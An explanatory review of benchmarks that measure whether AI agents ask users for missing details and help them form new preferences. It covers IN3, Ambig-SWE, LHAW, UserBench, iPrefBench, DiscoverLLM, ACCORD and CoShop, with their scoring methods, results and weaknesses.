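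High redundancy isn't always bad, because a person who writes two sentences about a long session will leave out many things that the judge is right to notice. The reverse problem is more serious for emergent goals. People can complain about a disabled button or an agent that ignored them, but they rarely complain about the lack of an option they have never seen. The café owner might praise the polished website sincerely and in detail, then switch to the rebuilt one as soon as they saw it.

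## How well do agents ask for what users already want?

The café owner couldn't ask for a page they had never imagined. Most elicitation benchmarks use an easier kind of user, whose preferences are already settled but hidden from the agent, so the answer key can stay the same throughout the conversation.

*Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark of this kind, called IN3. GPT-4 wrote short requests such as "Locate the best yoga class in my city". Human annotators listed what each request left out and ranked the missing details by importance, so the name of the city ranked above the meaning of "best". With students playing the users, GPT-4 asked about 75% of the most important missing details and 38% of the least important. It also judged correctly whether a request was vague 82% of the time, but 95 of the 108 test requests were vague, so a program that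 always answered "vague" would have scored 88%.

IN3 instructed models to look for missing details and gave them no other task. Later benchmarks give agents tasks to complete, and when details are missing, the agents can ask the user, look for the answer themselves, or guess.

### Removing details from a finished task

One way to make an incomplete task is to remove information from a complete one. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with 500 software issues from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests that people had checked for completeness. GPT-4o shortened each report, mostly by dropping code snippets and error messages. It also played the user, answering the agent's questions from the original report and replying "I don't have that information" to anything the report didn't cover. The researchers used ordinary software tests to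 check whether the agent had fixed the issue.

When the agents had to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) fixed 89% as many issues from the shortened reports as it did from the full ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from 2024, reached up to 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. These ratios are higher than the share of lost fixes that the questions recovered, because they also count issues the agent could have fixed without asking. Still, questions raised the number of fixes by up to 74% over working from the shortened reports alone.

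A second experiment made asking optional. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either a full report or a shortened one and recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told only that it could ask if something was unclear, it asked nothing on 44% of the shortened reports. When it was told that questions were critical to success, that figure fell to 18%, and it asked needless questions on only 3% of the full reports. With the same encouragement, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on 93% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the instructions, although it had averaged six questions per issue when asking was compulsory, more than any other model.

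Real vague reports may be harder to spot than the shortened ones Vijayvargiya and colleagues used. They found that real reports that annotators had marked as underspecified contained more error messages, file names and half-finished sentences. A rambling report full of technical detail may look more complete than a short summary, even if it never explains what the program should do.

Cutting a detail also doesn't guarantee that anyone will miss it. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, dealt with this by running agents on each shortened task to see what happened. Their method, published in February 2026, begins with a language model that splits a task's instructions into removable pieces of four types:

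- **Goals**, such as what a summary is for and how long it should be.
- **Constraints**, such as whether "top customers" means the biggest spenders or the most frequent buyers.
- **Inputs**, such as which dataset to use.
- **Context**, such as which team "the team" refers to.

The model rates each piece for criticality (would the task fail without it?) and guessability (could the agent work it out?), using 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. It then ranks the pieces by

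priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

If a task needs a particular file that the agent couldn't guess, the file's name has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so it is a good candidate for removal. A date format that scores 0.5 on both measures has a priority of only 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

These ratings are predictions, so Pu and colleagues checked them by having agents attempt each shortened task several times. They called the missing detail outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if the results varied and at least one attempt succeeded, and benign if every attempt succeeded. They also discarded cases where the cut had created a different but clear task. For example, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves "Find me all users", and an agent that returns everyone has understood that request correctly.

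The released set contains 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. They come from three existing benchmarks: SWE-Bench Pro (software repair), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated firm) and MCP-Atlas (use of many software tools). The simulated user answers questions about the missing pieces and tells the agent to use its best judgment about everything else.

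The MCP-Atlas results are the easiest to interpret because each variant has its own original task. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed at least once in three attempts, and the last column gives the share of lost ground recovered.

| Model | Full instructions | Details removed, no user | Details removed, with user | Attempts with a question | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
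| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50% | 43% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to recover the most, but the comparison is unfair to the first three models because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that those three had already completed at least once. This guaranteed them a score of 100 with full instructions and exaggerated how much they lost. The size of the drop also doesn't show how often vague instructions cause trouble in practice, because the researchers chose to make half of these variants outcome-critical.

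On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 completed 69% of the shortened tasks without a user and 91% with one, slightly more than its 88% on the original tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in only 11% of attempts and completed 79% with or without a user. It needed less help to begin with, so a small gain from interaction can reflect good guesses as well as poor questioning.

Pu and colleagues also tried replacing details with vague phrases such as "the file" instead of deleting them. Vague phrases could be particularly hard for agents, which often made a confident but wrong assumption, whereas a deletion sometimes left a gap they could notice. The released variants all use deletion. People who write vague instructions probably write "the file" more often than they leave the words out altogether, so agents may do worse with these users than the scores suggest.

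### Users who only hint

The simulated users in Ambig-SWE and LHAW answer questions directly, but those in *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, July 2025), a travel-planning benchmark, only hint at what they want. The researchers collected 82 preferences about flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants, and 902 indirect ways of expressing them. For example, a user who wants a direct flight mentions keeping a packed schedule and liking routes with little transit time. Each test trip combines several preferences at random. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts by giving only the basic facts of the trip and gives a hint when the agent asks about the right subject. If the agent uncovers no preferences for several turns, the user volunteers a hint, and the researchers count that preference separately from those the agent uncovered by asking.

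The agent searches a prepared database and recommends one option for each part of the trip. It scores 1 for the best-value option that satisfies every preference, 0.8 for any other option that satisfies them all, and 0 for anything else. On average, only 20% of the models' answers matched everything the user wanted. GPT-4o scored highest at 0.329, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.317 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the largest share of preferences by asking, 26.3%.

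Most of these models did about as well as random choice would, or worse. The database offers three or four suitable options for each part of a trip, along with ten that break a preference and five that are incomplete or irrelevant. An agent that ignored the user, discarded the irrelevant options and picked one of the rest at random would score a little over 0.2. Eight of the eleven models scored 0.21 or less.

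In a second version of the test, agents could recommend several options for each part of the trip, and only the best one counted. GPT-4o's score more than doubled, to 0.710, while the share of preferences it uncovered by asking fell from 24.1% to 13.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered 30.7%, the only result above 30% in either version, but scored lower, at 0.612. Qian and colleagues conclude that the higher scores came more often from guessing than from understanding what the user wanted.

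Longer conversations didn't reliably help. When the researchers allowed more turns, many agents repeated themselves or wandered off the subject.

### What to ask and what to work out

A good assistant asks only for details it can't infer. If someone says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", their past bookings identify the restaurant, but probably not how many people are coming this time. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, published October 27, 2026) contains 130 phone tasks built around this distinction. The agent operates 26 mock iPhone apps for a fictional user called Jordan Avery and can read a log of 3,051 things that Avery has done. Every missing detail can either be inferred from the log or be learned only by asking. Where possible, the answers that require asking differ from the apps' default settings, so an agent can't succeed by leaving a form unchanged. Claude Sonnet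 5 plays Avery and answers only what the agent asks.

The seven models tested are the most recent in this group of benchmarks, and all of them asked for less than half of the ask-only details. Claude Opus 5, the best of them, asked for 44.2%, and the others asked for between 10.6% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) and 25.7% (Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next). Claude Opus 5 completed 91.6% of the required actions, such as making a booking, but got every detail right in only 47.7% of tasks.

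When Ning and colleagues read failed attempts by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8-27B, they found two reasons why the agents hadn't asked the user. Sometimes the agent noticed that a detail was missing and guessed anyway. Qwen often considered asking the user in its written reasoning, then settled on a guess. At other times the agent didn't notice that there was a decision to make. One agent, asked to book a round trip with no dates, accepted the dates already in the app's form. Telling an agent to ask when it is unsure might help with the first problem, but the instruction wouldn't apply to the second because the agent wasn't unsure.

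With more of Avery's history, Qwen 3.8-27B got better at inferring habits and asked fewer needless questions, but the share of ask-only details it requested fell from 33.6% with no history to 21.2% with the full log. Perhaps a long history makes it seem that the answer must already be in it.

Past work helps more when it belongs to the same project. *π-Bench*, published in May 2026, covers 20 work sessions for each of five fictional professionals, including a pharmacist and a law trainee. Later tasks can depend on conventions set in earlier ones, such as how to name a file. The simulated user, played by GPT-5.4, eventually states any requirement that the agent has neither met nor asked about, so *π-Bench* scores proactivity separately from completeness. Proactivity is the share of hidden requirements that the agent met or asked about before the user stated them, and completeness is the share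 of a checklist that the work satisfies.

GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity, at 67.0%, and scored 65.6% for completeness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.5% for proactivity and 67.6% for completeness. Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6% for completeness but only 43.1% for proactivity, because it often waited for the user to supply what was missing. On legal handovers, the models averaged 84.1% for completeness and 38.1% for proactivity. They could draft the document, but they often left it to the user to point out missing materials and follow-up work. In an experiment with three of the models, removing the earlier sessions in a group of linked tasks lowered proactivity by an average of 9.5 points and completeness by only 2.5 points.

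In ATRBench, agents have no record to consult, and the answers to their questions matter only in later sessions. Wu and colleagues found that models chose better questions when they also chose when to ask. Among the four models that voluntarily asked a meaningful number of questions, 10% to 22% of questions matched a hidden preference, compared with 6% to 10% when every session required a question.

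In SpecBench, the agent asks its questions before any building begins. *Turning Intent into Specifications*, by Wang, Han and colleagues, describes 50 software projects, each with 80 multiple-choice design questions. A simulated user answers these in advance to create the answer key. The agent sees a short request and a summary of the user's past conversations, asks up to five or ten questions, and then predicts the user's choices. In a second task, the agent writes a full specification, and a panel of LLM judges rates it.

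Claude Code running Opus 4.6 (2026) predicted the choices better with ten questions than with none in 80% of cases. Gemini CLI, running the older Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), improved in 61% of cases and stopped asking early in 17% of runs, although it was told to stop only if it was confident about all 80 answers. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent that fills gaps with guesses may produce "a polished version of a wrong software product", which is an example of first-request overfitting.

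### The cost of asking too much

Making agents ask more would easily improve most of these results, but somebody has to answer the questions, and an agent that checks every detail is hardly worth delegating to. The tests handle this in different ways.

| Benchmark | Date of results | How over-asking counts against the agent |
|---|---|---|
| UserBench | July 2025 | A separate timing score gives less credit for later correct answers |
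| Ambig-SWE | 2025 | The share of complete reports that the agent asks about anyway |
| LHAW | February 2026 | The gain in task success per question |
| π-Bench | May 2026 | The number of turns, reported separately |
| ATRBench | May 2026 | The number of questions per session, reported separately |
| SpecBench | 2026 | A limit of five or ten questions |
| iPrefBench | October 2026 | The share of requests that obtain a new ask-only detail |

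Some of these penalties have odd effects. UserBench's timing score multiplies the credit for a correct answer by 1/(*i* + 1), where *i* is the turn on which it first appears. Claude Sonnet 4 found a suitable option for 32% of the parts of a trip, in about five turns. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, did so for only 19%, in about two turns. Qwen still scored slightly higher, 0.039 to 0.038, though few travellers would accept an unsuitable hotel to save three turns.

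Gain per question has a similar weakness, because an agent can raise it by asking only when the benefit is obvious. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question in LHAW, on TheAgentCompany, where it asked questions in 18% of attempts and raised its success rate by 4.8 points. Claude Opus 4.5 gained a third as much per question on the same tasks but improved by 7.1 points overall. The measure is more useful when two agents improve by the same amount. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions.

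The benefit of each additional question matters more than the average benefit. In another LHAW experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked either for a supervisor who was waiting to answer questions or for a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. It asked the supervisor 266 questions over 300 attempts and the executive 124. Its average score for partial progress was 64.9% with the supervisor, 56.0% with the executive and 39.3% with nobody to ask. The executive's 124 questions raised the score by about 0.13 percentage points each, and the supervisor's extra 142 raised it by about 0.06 each. Whether the extra questions were worth asking depends on how disruptive an interruption is, which varies by user and which Pu and colleagues don't try to estimate.

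The iPrefBench results show a similar decline. Ning and colleagues added a step in which the agent had to look for gaps and ask about them before starting work. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, and the share of ask-only details it requested rose from 25.7% to 85.0%. But the share of its requests that were useful fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. For every 100 ask-only details, Sonnet made about 43 requests and obtained 26 details without the added step, compared with 200 requests and 85 details with it. The 157 extra requests therefore yielded 59 more details, and the other extra requests were needless or repeated.

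Encouragement doesn't always involve this trade-off. When Ambig-SWE's instructions stressed the importance of asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked about shortened reports more often and about complete ones less often, with needless questions falling from 8% to 3%. This suggests the model could tell the two kinds of report apart better than its default behaviour implied. Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, asked about nearly everything when encouraged.

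Agents can ask fewer questions if they look for the answer first. In the compulsory-question experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code and then asked about what it couldn't find there, while Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately. Claude asked 4.0 questions per issue and Qwen 6.0, yet they obtained almost the same amount of information by one automatic measure. Agents can also consult a simulation of the user. Buddy, an agent that Wang and colleagues built with Opus 4.6, shows each design choice to three simulated users based on the real user's past conversations, and asks the real user only if the three disagree or are unsure. On the specification-writing task, it asked the fewest questions of any agent tested. The judges gave its specifications an average of 4.28 out of 5, against 4.24 for Claude Code with the same model, so the reduction in questions is stronger evidence for Buddy's approach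 than the difference in quality.

Agents seem to ask too little more often than too much. Qian and colleagues rarely saw a model in UserBench delay answering by repeatedly asking for more information, and in the October 2026 results on phone tasks, agents still left out most of the questions they needed to ask. But an LLM judge found needless questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 attempts on MCP-Atlas that included any questions, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Instructing both models to ask more would help Gemini 3 Flash but make GPT-5.2 more annoying.

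### The limits of a fixed answer key

In all these tests, the agent has to elicit information that already exists, whereas a user who hasn't yet formed a preference would have no answer to give. The simulated user's instructions in LHAW contain the sentence missing from the task, so a precise enough question will always retrieve it. In Ambig-SWE, the reply "I don't have that information" means only that the agent asked about the wrong thing.

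UserBench describes its users as having goals that emerge and evolve during the conversation, but each user's preferences are fixed before the first message and revealed gradually. iPrefBench does include changes of mind, such as a traveller who used to book window seats and now books aisle seats. The agent has to notice this change in the log but can't influence it, because it happened before the task began.

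An agent scored against a fixed answer key also gets no credit for a better idea. Suppose an agent learns that a traveller wants a direct flight, then suggests a route through Lisbon that costs half as much and leaves an evening free there. A real traveller might be delighted, but UserBench would give that flight a zero because it breaks a preference. ColBench has the same limitation, because a simulated user judges the agent's web page against a finished one that the agent can't see. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their own benchmark, noting that real preferences can conflict, change or depend on context, so there may be no single correct answer.

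SpecBench comes closest to rewarding discovery. One of its five ratings for a written specification is "insight", which covers useful ideas that the user hadn't thought of. But the user is simulated and LLM judges decide whether the ideas are useful, so no real person changes their mind. In the prediction task, by contrast, Wang and colleagues don't score design questions that the simulated user marks "no strong preference". This is sensible for testing whether an agent can find out what the user wants, but it removes the questions on which a real user would be most likely to form a preference after seeing a draft.

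## Can agents help users find preferences they have not yet formed?

To test whether an agent can help someone form a preference, a benchmark needs a simulated user who doesn't yet know what they want and a rule for what makes them realise it. The choice of rule matters because agents score well by doing whatever it rewards.

### How a simulated user comes to want something

The most detailed rule comes from DiscoverLLM, a training method that Kim and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Its simulated users have an average of 27 preferences each, arranged in five or six trees for separate aspects of the work, such as subject or tone. One tree might start with "includes an animal", lead to "includes a pet", and then split into "includes a cat" and "set indoors". The user must realise that they want a pet before they can want a cat, but they can settle on the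 cat and the indoor setting in either order.

Every preference is undiscovered, emerging or discovered, and its state controls what the user can say about it:

- **Discovered:** the user can ask for it plainly ("I want it to be about a cat, not a dog").
- **Emerging:** the user can only hint at it ("maybe a smaller, more domestic animal?").
- **Undiscovered:** the user can say that something about the subject feels wrong, but not what would be better.

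If the agent asks "What kind of animal?" before the user has discovered that they want the draft to be about a pet, the user can't answer. Showing them a draft about a dog works better. Because a dog is a pet, the user immediately discovers that preference. A draft about a cat would take the user two steps at once. Questions also work if they name the right thing, as in "Would you like it to be about a pet?"

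Options that are related to a preference but don't match it also advance it, but more slowly. Each preference has a threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1. When a reply contains such options, the simulator multiplies their number by 0.25. If the result exceeds the threshold, the preference moves up one state and the threshold returns to its original value. Otherwise the simulator subtracts the result from the threshold, so their effect accumulates across replies.

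Suppose the user knows that they want a pet, and "cat" has a threshold of 0.6. The agent offers a dog and a parrot, which score 0.5. This is below the threshold, but the threshold then falls to 0.1. On the next turn the agent offers a hamster, which scores 0.25, and "cat" becomes "emerging". The user can now hint that they want something slightly different from a hamster. This process imitates reasonably well how the essay writer learned from unsuccessful drafts.

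The simulator uses only one tree at a time, because Kim and colleagues assume that people concentrate on one aspect of a task before moving to the next. An agent that proposes a new subject, tone and structure in one message therefore gets credit for only one of them.

A language model generated the preference trees, so Kim and colleagues asked 38 crowdworkers to check 314 pairs, each linking a general preference to one below it that was meant to be more specific. The crowdworkers judged that 86% of the pairs concerned the same aspect of the work, and that in 85% of those the lower preference was meaningfully more specific. Every model was tested with the same imperfect links.

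To train a model, Kim and colleagues reward each reply for the preferences it brings out and penalise it for length:

reward = preferences newly discovered − min(1, 0.001 × max(0, tokens − 250))

Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. A reply of 650 tokens that brings out two preferences scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. The length penalty can't exceed 1, so a reply that brings out at least one preference can't score below zero, however long it is. The last stage of training raises the allowance from 250 tokens to 500. In practice the penalty had little effect. When Kim and colleagues trained a version of one model without it, the model brought out slightly more preferences and its conversations were only 2% longer.

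### A score that depends on the other models

For evaluation, Kim and colleagues use a discovery score that ignores preferences that every model found and those that no model found:

discovery = (found by this model − found by all models) / (found by at least one model − found by all models)

Suppose the models find eight preferences between them, every model finds the same three of those, and the model being scored finds five in total. Its score is (5 − 3) / (8 − 3) = 0.4. A preference still emerging when the conversation ends counts as half.

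The score excludes preferences that are too easy or too hard to distinguish the models, but this makes each model's score depend on the others. If an agent finds five preferences, including three that every model finds, and the models together find eight, it scores (5 − 3) / (8 − 3) = 0.4. Adding a stronger model that finds two preferences no other model found lowers that score to (5 − 3) / (10 − 3) = 0.29, while instead adding a weak model that finds only one of the three easy preferences raises it to (5 − 1) / (8 − 1) = 0.57. A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that an agent found 40% of what the user could have wanted.

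Adding a model to the comparison can change the order of the other models' average scores, because it changes how much each task contributes to the average, though it can't change their order on any single task. Kim and colleagues' figures also vary between tables. In creative writing, Qwen3-8B scores 35.2 out of 100 in the main results and 38.8 in the experiment on the length penalty. A prompt that encourages collaboration raises its score to 39.0 in the main results but lowers it to 37.7 in the other experiment. Different comparison models or random variation between conversations could explain this. Either way, a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

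### Drafts, options and questions

Kim and colleagues tested their method on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and Qwen3-8B (2025). In each five-turn conversation, a simulated user wanted a story, an article or a drawing in SVG, an image format made of code. The table shows the discovery scores out of 100.

| Model | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
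| Llama, prompted to collaborate | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| Llama, trained with DiscoverLLM | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, as released | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, prompted to collaborate | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, trained with DiscoverLLM | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

Both trained models learned first from good simulated conversations and then from pairs of better and worse replies. Qwen was also trained directly against the simulator. Training improved results in five of the six comparisons with the released models, and the exception was Llama in technical writing. News articles share conventions that a draft has to get right first, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the trained model varied them instead of following them.

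The prompt helped Qwen in both kinds of writing and hurt Llama on every task. It included instructions to offer suggestions, but also to ask for clarification whenever a request was unclear. Llama mostly responded with clarifying questions that the user couldn't answer, while Qwen offered concrete options. Llama's drop is therefore partly due to following an instruction suited to users who have preferences but haven't stated them, and it doesn't show that a better prompt would fail. CollabLLM, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained mainly to ask clarifying questions, also scored below the released model on all three tasks.

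Without the prompt, Qwen rarely offered alternatives. Kim and colleagues used a language model to label each turn of the creative-writing conversations as convergent, usually meaning a single draft, or divergent, meaning several options or questions. The released model's turns were all convergent in 91% of three-turn stretches. In one conversation, the user asked for a story about a corporate fugitive who is secretly the CEO, and was vaguely unhappy with the setting and the technology. The released model changed minor details and presented the same story again. The trained model offered three different directions, which helped the user realise that they wanted a cyberpunk setting and stolen technology.

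Offering options all the time didn't work either. One version of Qwen was trained only to imitate good conversations, without comparing better and worse replies. In 43% of its three-turn stretches, all three turns were divergent. A test that relied on an LLM judge would have rated this version an excellent collaborator, because the judge gave it 90.4 out of 100 for interactivity, compared with 36.2 for the released model. But its discovery score was 34.9, slightly below the released model's 35.2.

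Constantly offering options probably fails because users need something definite to react to. Once a draft contains a pet, the user can start to think about which pet and where it lives, but a fourth list of possible subjects doesn't help them do that. The version of Qwen with the highest discovery score in creative writing also mixed drafts and options most evenly. However, the imitation-only version wrote less than half as much as the released model, so its users also had less to react to.

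At the end of each conversation, Kim and colleagues asked the model for a complete piece. The models' pieces satisfied only 26% to 39% of the most specific preferences, even excluding those that no model satisfied.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether Llama's gains depended on the simulator. They replaced the simulator's language model with GPT-5.4-mini and then Claude Haiku 4.5, and in other runs changed the rules. The trained version of Llama stayed ahead of the best alternative by 2.8 to 4.4 points on average. The ranking of the weaker models was less stable. When near misses counted three times as much, the prompted version's average rose from 40.5 to 50.8, just above the released model's 50.3. Whether prompting hurts Llama therefore depends on how much people learn from near misses, and Kim and colleagues chose a value for this without measuring it.

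### What happened with real people

Kim and colleagues then recruited 75 people to write a story, poem or personal essay with the released version of Qwen, the prompted version or a version trained with DiscoverLLM. Each person had a conversation of at least eight turns. Among those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the released version and 72% for the prompted one. These percentages fit three groups of 25, in which case the counts would be 21, 20 and 18, and the trained and released versions would differ by one person.

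People who used the trained version were also happier with the final writing, spent less time on it and were already more satisfied by the third turn. They praised its suggestions, though some found the options "overwhelming", and one complained that it deleted an idea they had asked it to adjust. People who used the released version said it followed commands reliably but repeated itself and made only minor changes. One person wrote that the prompted version's options "triggered thoughts and ideas of my own", which is the effect the simulator is supposed to imitate. Others felt the prompted version wasted time before starting.

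The simulator ranked the prompted version above the released one in creative writing, but people rated it lower. The difference was only two people, so this may be chance. The study measured satisfaction, which can rise because a model is quick and pleasant to use. It didn't measure whether people formed preferences they wouldn't have formed otherwise. A switching test between stories written with different versions would come closer to measuring this.

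The researchers also used the conversations to check the simulator's assumption that users never take a preference back. A language model flagged possible reversals, and the researchers read every flagged case. They found real reversals in only 4 of the 75 conversations, though the model may have missed others. In one, a person asked for free verse and later wanted the poem to rhyme. Reversals are probably more common in longer projects, since these people spent only about 15 minutes on a short piece of writing and had no client, colleagues or test players to change their minds. *SWE-WhatIf* (November 2026), a test for coding agents, allows for reversals. Its simulated users have some wishes that stay blocked until a condition is met, and they can later drop a wish under other conditions.

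### When only the exact feature counts

Near misses earn nothing in *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark published in August 2026 with 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel-booking tasks. It covers four kinds of preference, which one of its sample tasks illustrates with a person buying protein powder:

- **Hard underspecification** is a hidden preference that the product must satisfy, such as being dairy-free.
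- **Soft underspecification** is a hidden preference with some flexibility. The buyer would like a powder without genetically modified ingredients, and one that has them still earns 0.4 of a point.
- **An unachievable preference** is for something unavailable. The buyer wants strawberry but will accept vanilla after learning that there is no strawberry, and vanilla then earns full credit.
- **A triggered preference** is an unformed preference. The buyer wants a 19-serving pack, but only once the agent has mentioned that size.

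If the agent asks a general question about pack sizes, the simulated user deflects it. GPT-5.1 plays the user, and a second language model call checks each reply and can trigger up to five rewrites.

An agent's outcome score is its average credit across all the preferences, or zero if it buys the wrong kind of product:

outcome score = total credit / number of preferences

Suppose the agent buys a vanilla powder that is within the $45 budget and free of dairy and gluten, but contains genetically modified ingredients and comes in a 30-serving tub. It gets full credit for four preferences, 0.4 for the ingredients and nothing for the pack size, so it scores 4.4 / 6 = 0.73. This score is fairly high even though the agent never brought out the buyer's unformed preference. In travel, the benchmark averages the scores for each booking.

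Two other measures are stricter. The task score is also zero if an agent runs out of steps before finishing, and the perfect outcome rate counts only tasks in which the agent satisfied every preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best perfect outcome rates, with 29.1% in shopping and 21% in travel.

The table shows agents' average credit under the standard prompt for the two kinds of preference they had the most trouble with. Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024 and the other models from 2025, so the strongest models of December 2026 might do considerably better.

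| Model | Unachievable, shopping | Triggered, shopping | Unachievable, travel | Triggered, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

*ACCORD* also tried a prompt that made the agent declare before every step whether it was unsure about the user's preferences. The agent then had to speak to the user if it was unsure and act otherwise. This didn't help consistently. Llama talked so much that it finished only 22.5% of the travel tasks, compared with 95.7% under the standard prompt. GPT-5.1's score on triggered preferences in shopping rose from 0.18 to 0.30, the highest of any model, but the 100 shopping tasks contain only about 35 such preferences, so the gain is roughly four preferences.

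The number of runs behind the results is also unclear. The text gives one run per task, but the caption of the main table gives three. Most of the percentages are whole numbers, as they would be with 100 runs, but GPT-4.1 finished 91.3% of the shopping tasks, which would require more than 100. Perhaps the number of runs varied between models.

The paper concludes that triggered preferences are "universally the hardest dynamic". This is true in shopping for every model under both prompts, but in travel, unachievable preferences scored lower than triggered ones in six of the ten combinations of model and prompt, including both prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

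The design of the travel tasks may explain some of this. For each unachievable preference, the tasks include a decoy option that satisfies all the user's other preferences but not the fallback. An agent that books the decoy gets no credit for the unachievable preference but full credit for the triggered one, even if it never mentioned the relevant feature. Each booking also has only about 14 options, including one that satisfies everything, so an agent that handles the other preferences well will often pick an option that happens to satisfy the triggered one.

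DeepSeek-V3.2 sent the user no messages in at least half of the shopping tasks it finished under the standard prompt, so it can't have triggered any preferences in those tasks. Its score of 0.15 is probably partly due to luck.

The simulator also makes mistakes that can lower good agents' scores. The simulated user should reveal a triggered preference when the agent mentions the exact feature, but it did so in only 78% of checks in shopping and 75% in travel. An agent could bring up the right feature, hear nothing useful and reasonably conclude that the user didn't care about it. The opposite mistake, revealing a preference too early, was rare. Agents therefore can't be expected to score close to 1, and the low shopping scores partly reflect the simulator's mistakes.

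### Is it better to show options or ask questions?

Both of these benchmarks assume that a specific option can bring out an unformed preference but an open question can't. Some evidence from human users supports this. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy, including its price, neckline and material. For each feature, people could answer the question, say that they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

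The study had no comparison group, and people chose the kind of help they received, so the results don't show that examples work better than explanations. The study also counted any written answer as a preference, even though some people may have answered because the form asked them again. But it shows that a direct question is often not enough to draw out a preference, even about something as familiar as a sweater.

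The study supports a distinction from economics that the researchers build into their own benchmark, CoShop. Shoppers can judge some features, such as price, without help. For others, such as a style they'll recognise on sight, they need to see examples. For a third kind, they need an explanation. A new hiker, for example, can't say how deep the lugs on a boot's sole should be until they learn what lugs do. In CoShop, asking a question brings out preferences only about the first kind of feature, while the others require an example or an explanation.

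The agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns about clothes, films or books, and then recommends five items. The shopper picks one using only the preferences they have formed by then. The agent succeeds if the real customer behind the simulation bought that item or rated it highly. In results from June 2026, GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when questions could bring out every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it had a full list of preferences from the start, but 27.6% when it had to help the shopper form them.

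In the conversations Saracay and colleagues examined, the agents asked questions and showed items but never volunteered an explanation of a technical feature. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and used a fifth of its questions to ask shoppers to confirm something they had already said. When agents showed items, they often described them by features the shopper had already mentioned. In 35% of GPT-4.1-mini's conversations, the shopper asked for more detail about an item and learned nothing new.

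CoShop probably exaggerates the disadvantage of asking questions rather than showing items. It uses a customer's past purchases to decide which preferences a question can reveal, without checking whether the customer could have answered. As a result, no simulated clothes shopper knows whether they want something waterproof until they see an example, though most people could answer immediately. The program that reads the agents' messages also identified features less accurately in questions (74% correct) than in the items shown (94%), so agents sometimes asked about the right feature without getting credit.

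Older research suggests that questions can do harm as well as fail to help. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) describes a student looking for a cheap, unfurnished place close to the university. A search tool asks whether the student wants a room, a studio or an apartment. The student has no preference, but answers "an apartment" because apartments are usually unfurnished. The tool then ranks apartments above the unfurnished studio that would have suited the student best. The student answered sincerely, but was only guessing at how to get an unfurnished place. If the tool had shown a furnished room, the student could have objected to the furniture directly.

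Showing only the best matches can keep users from discovering what else they care about. Someone who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life may see only machines that weigh about three kilograms, and never consider weight. A lighter laptop might be the most useful one to show, even if it matches the request less well. Viappiani and colleagues had 40 people use two search tools, one that showed only the best matches and one that added suggestions chosen to appeal to preferences they might not have mentioned. With the suggestions, people stated more preferences, and their accuracy in finding the option they liked best rose by up to 78% for about the same effort. Both tools showed examples, so the improvement came from choosing more varied ones.

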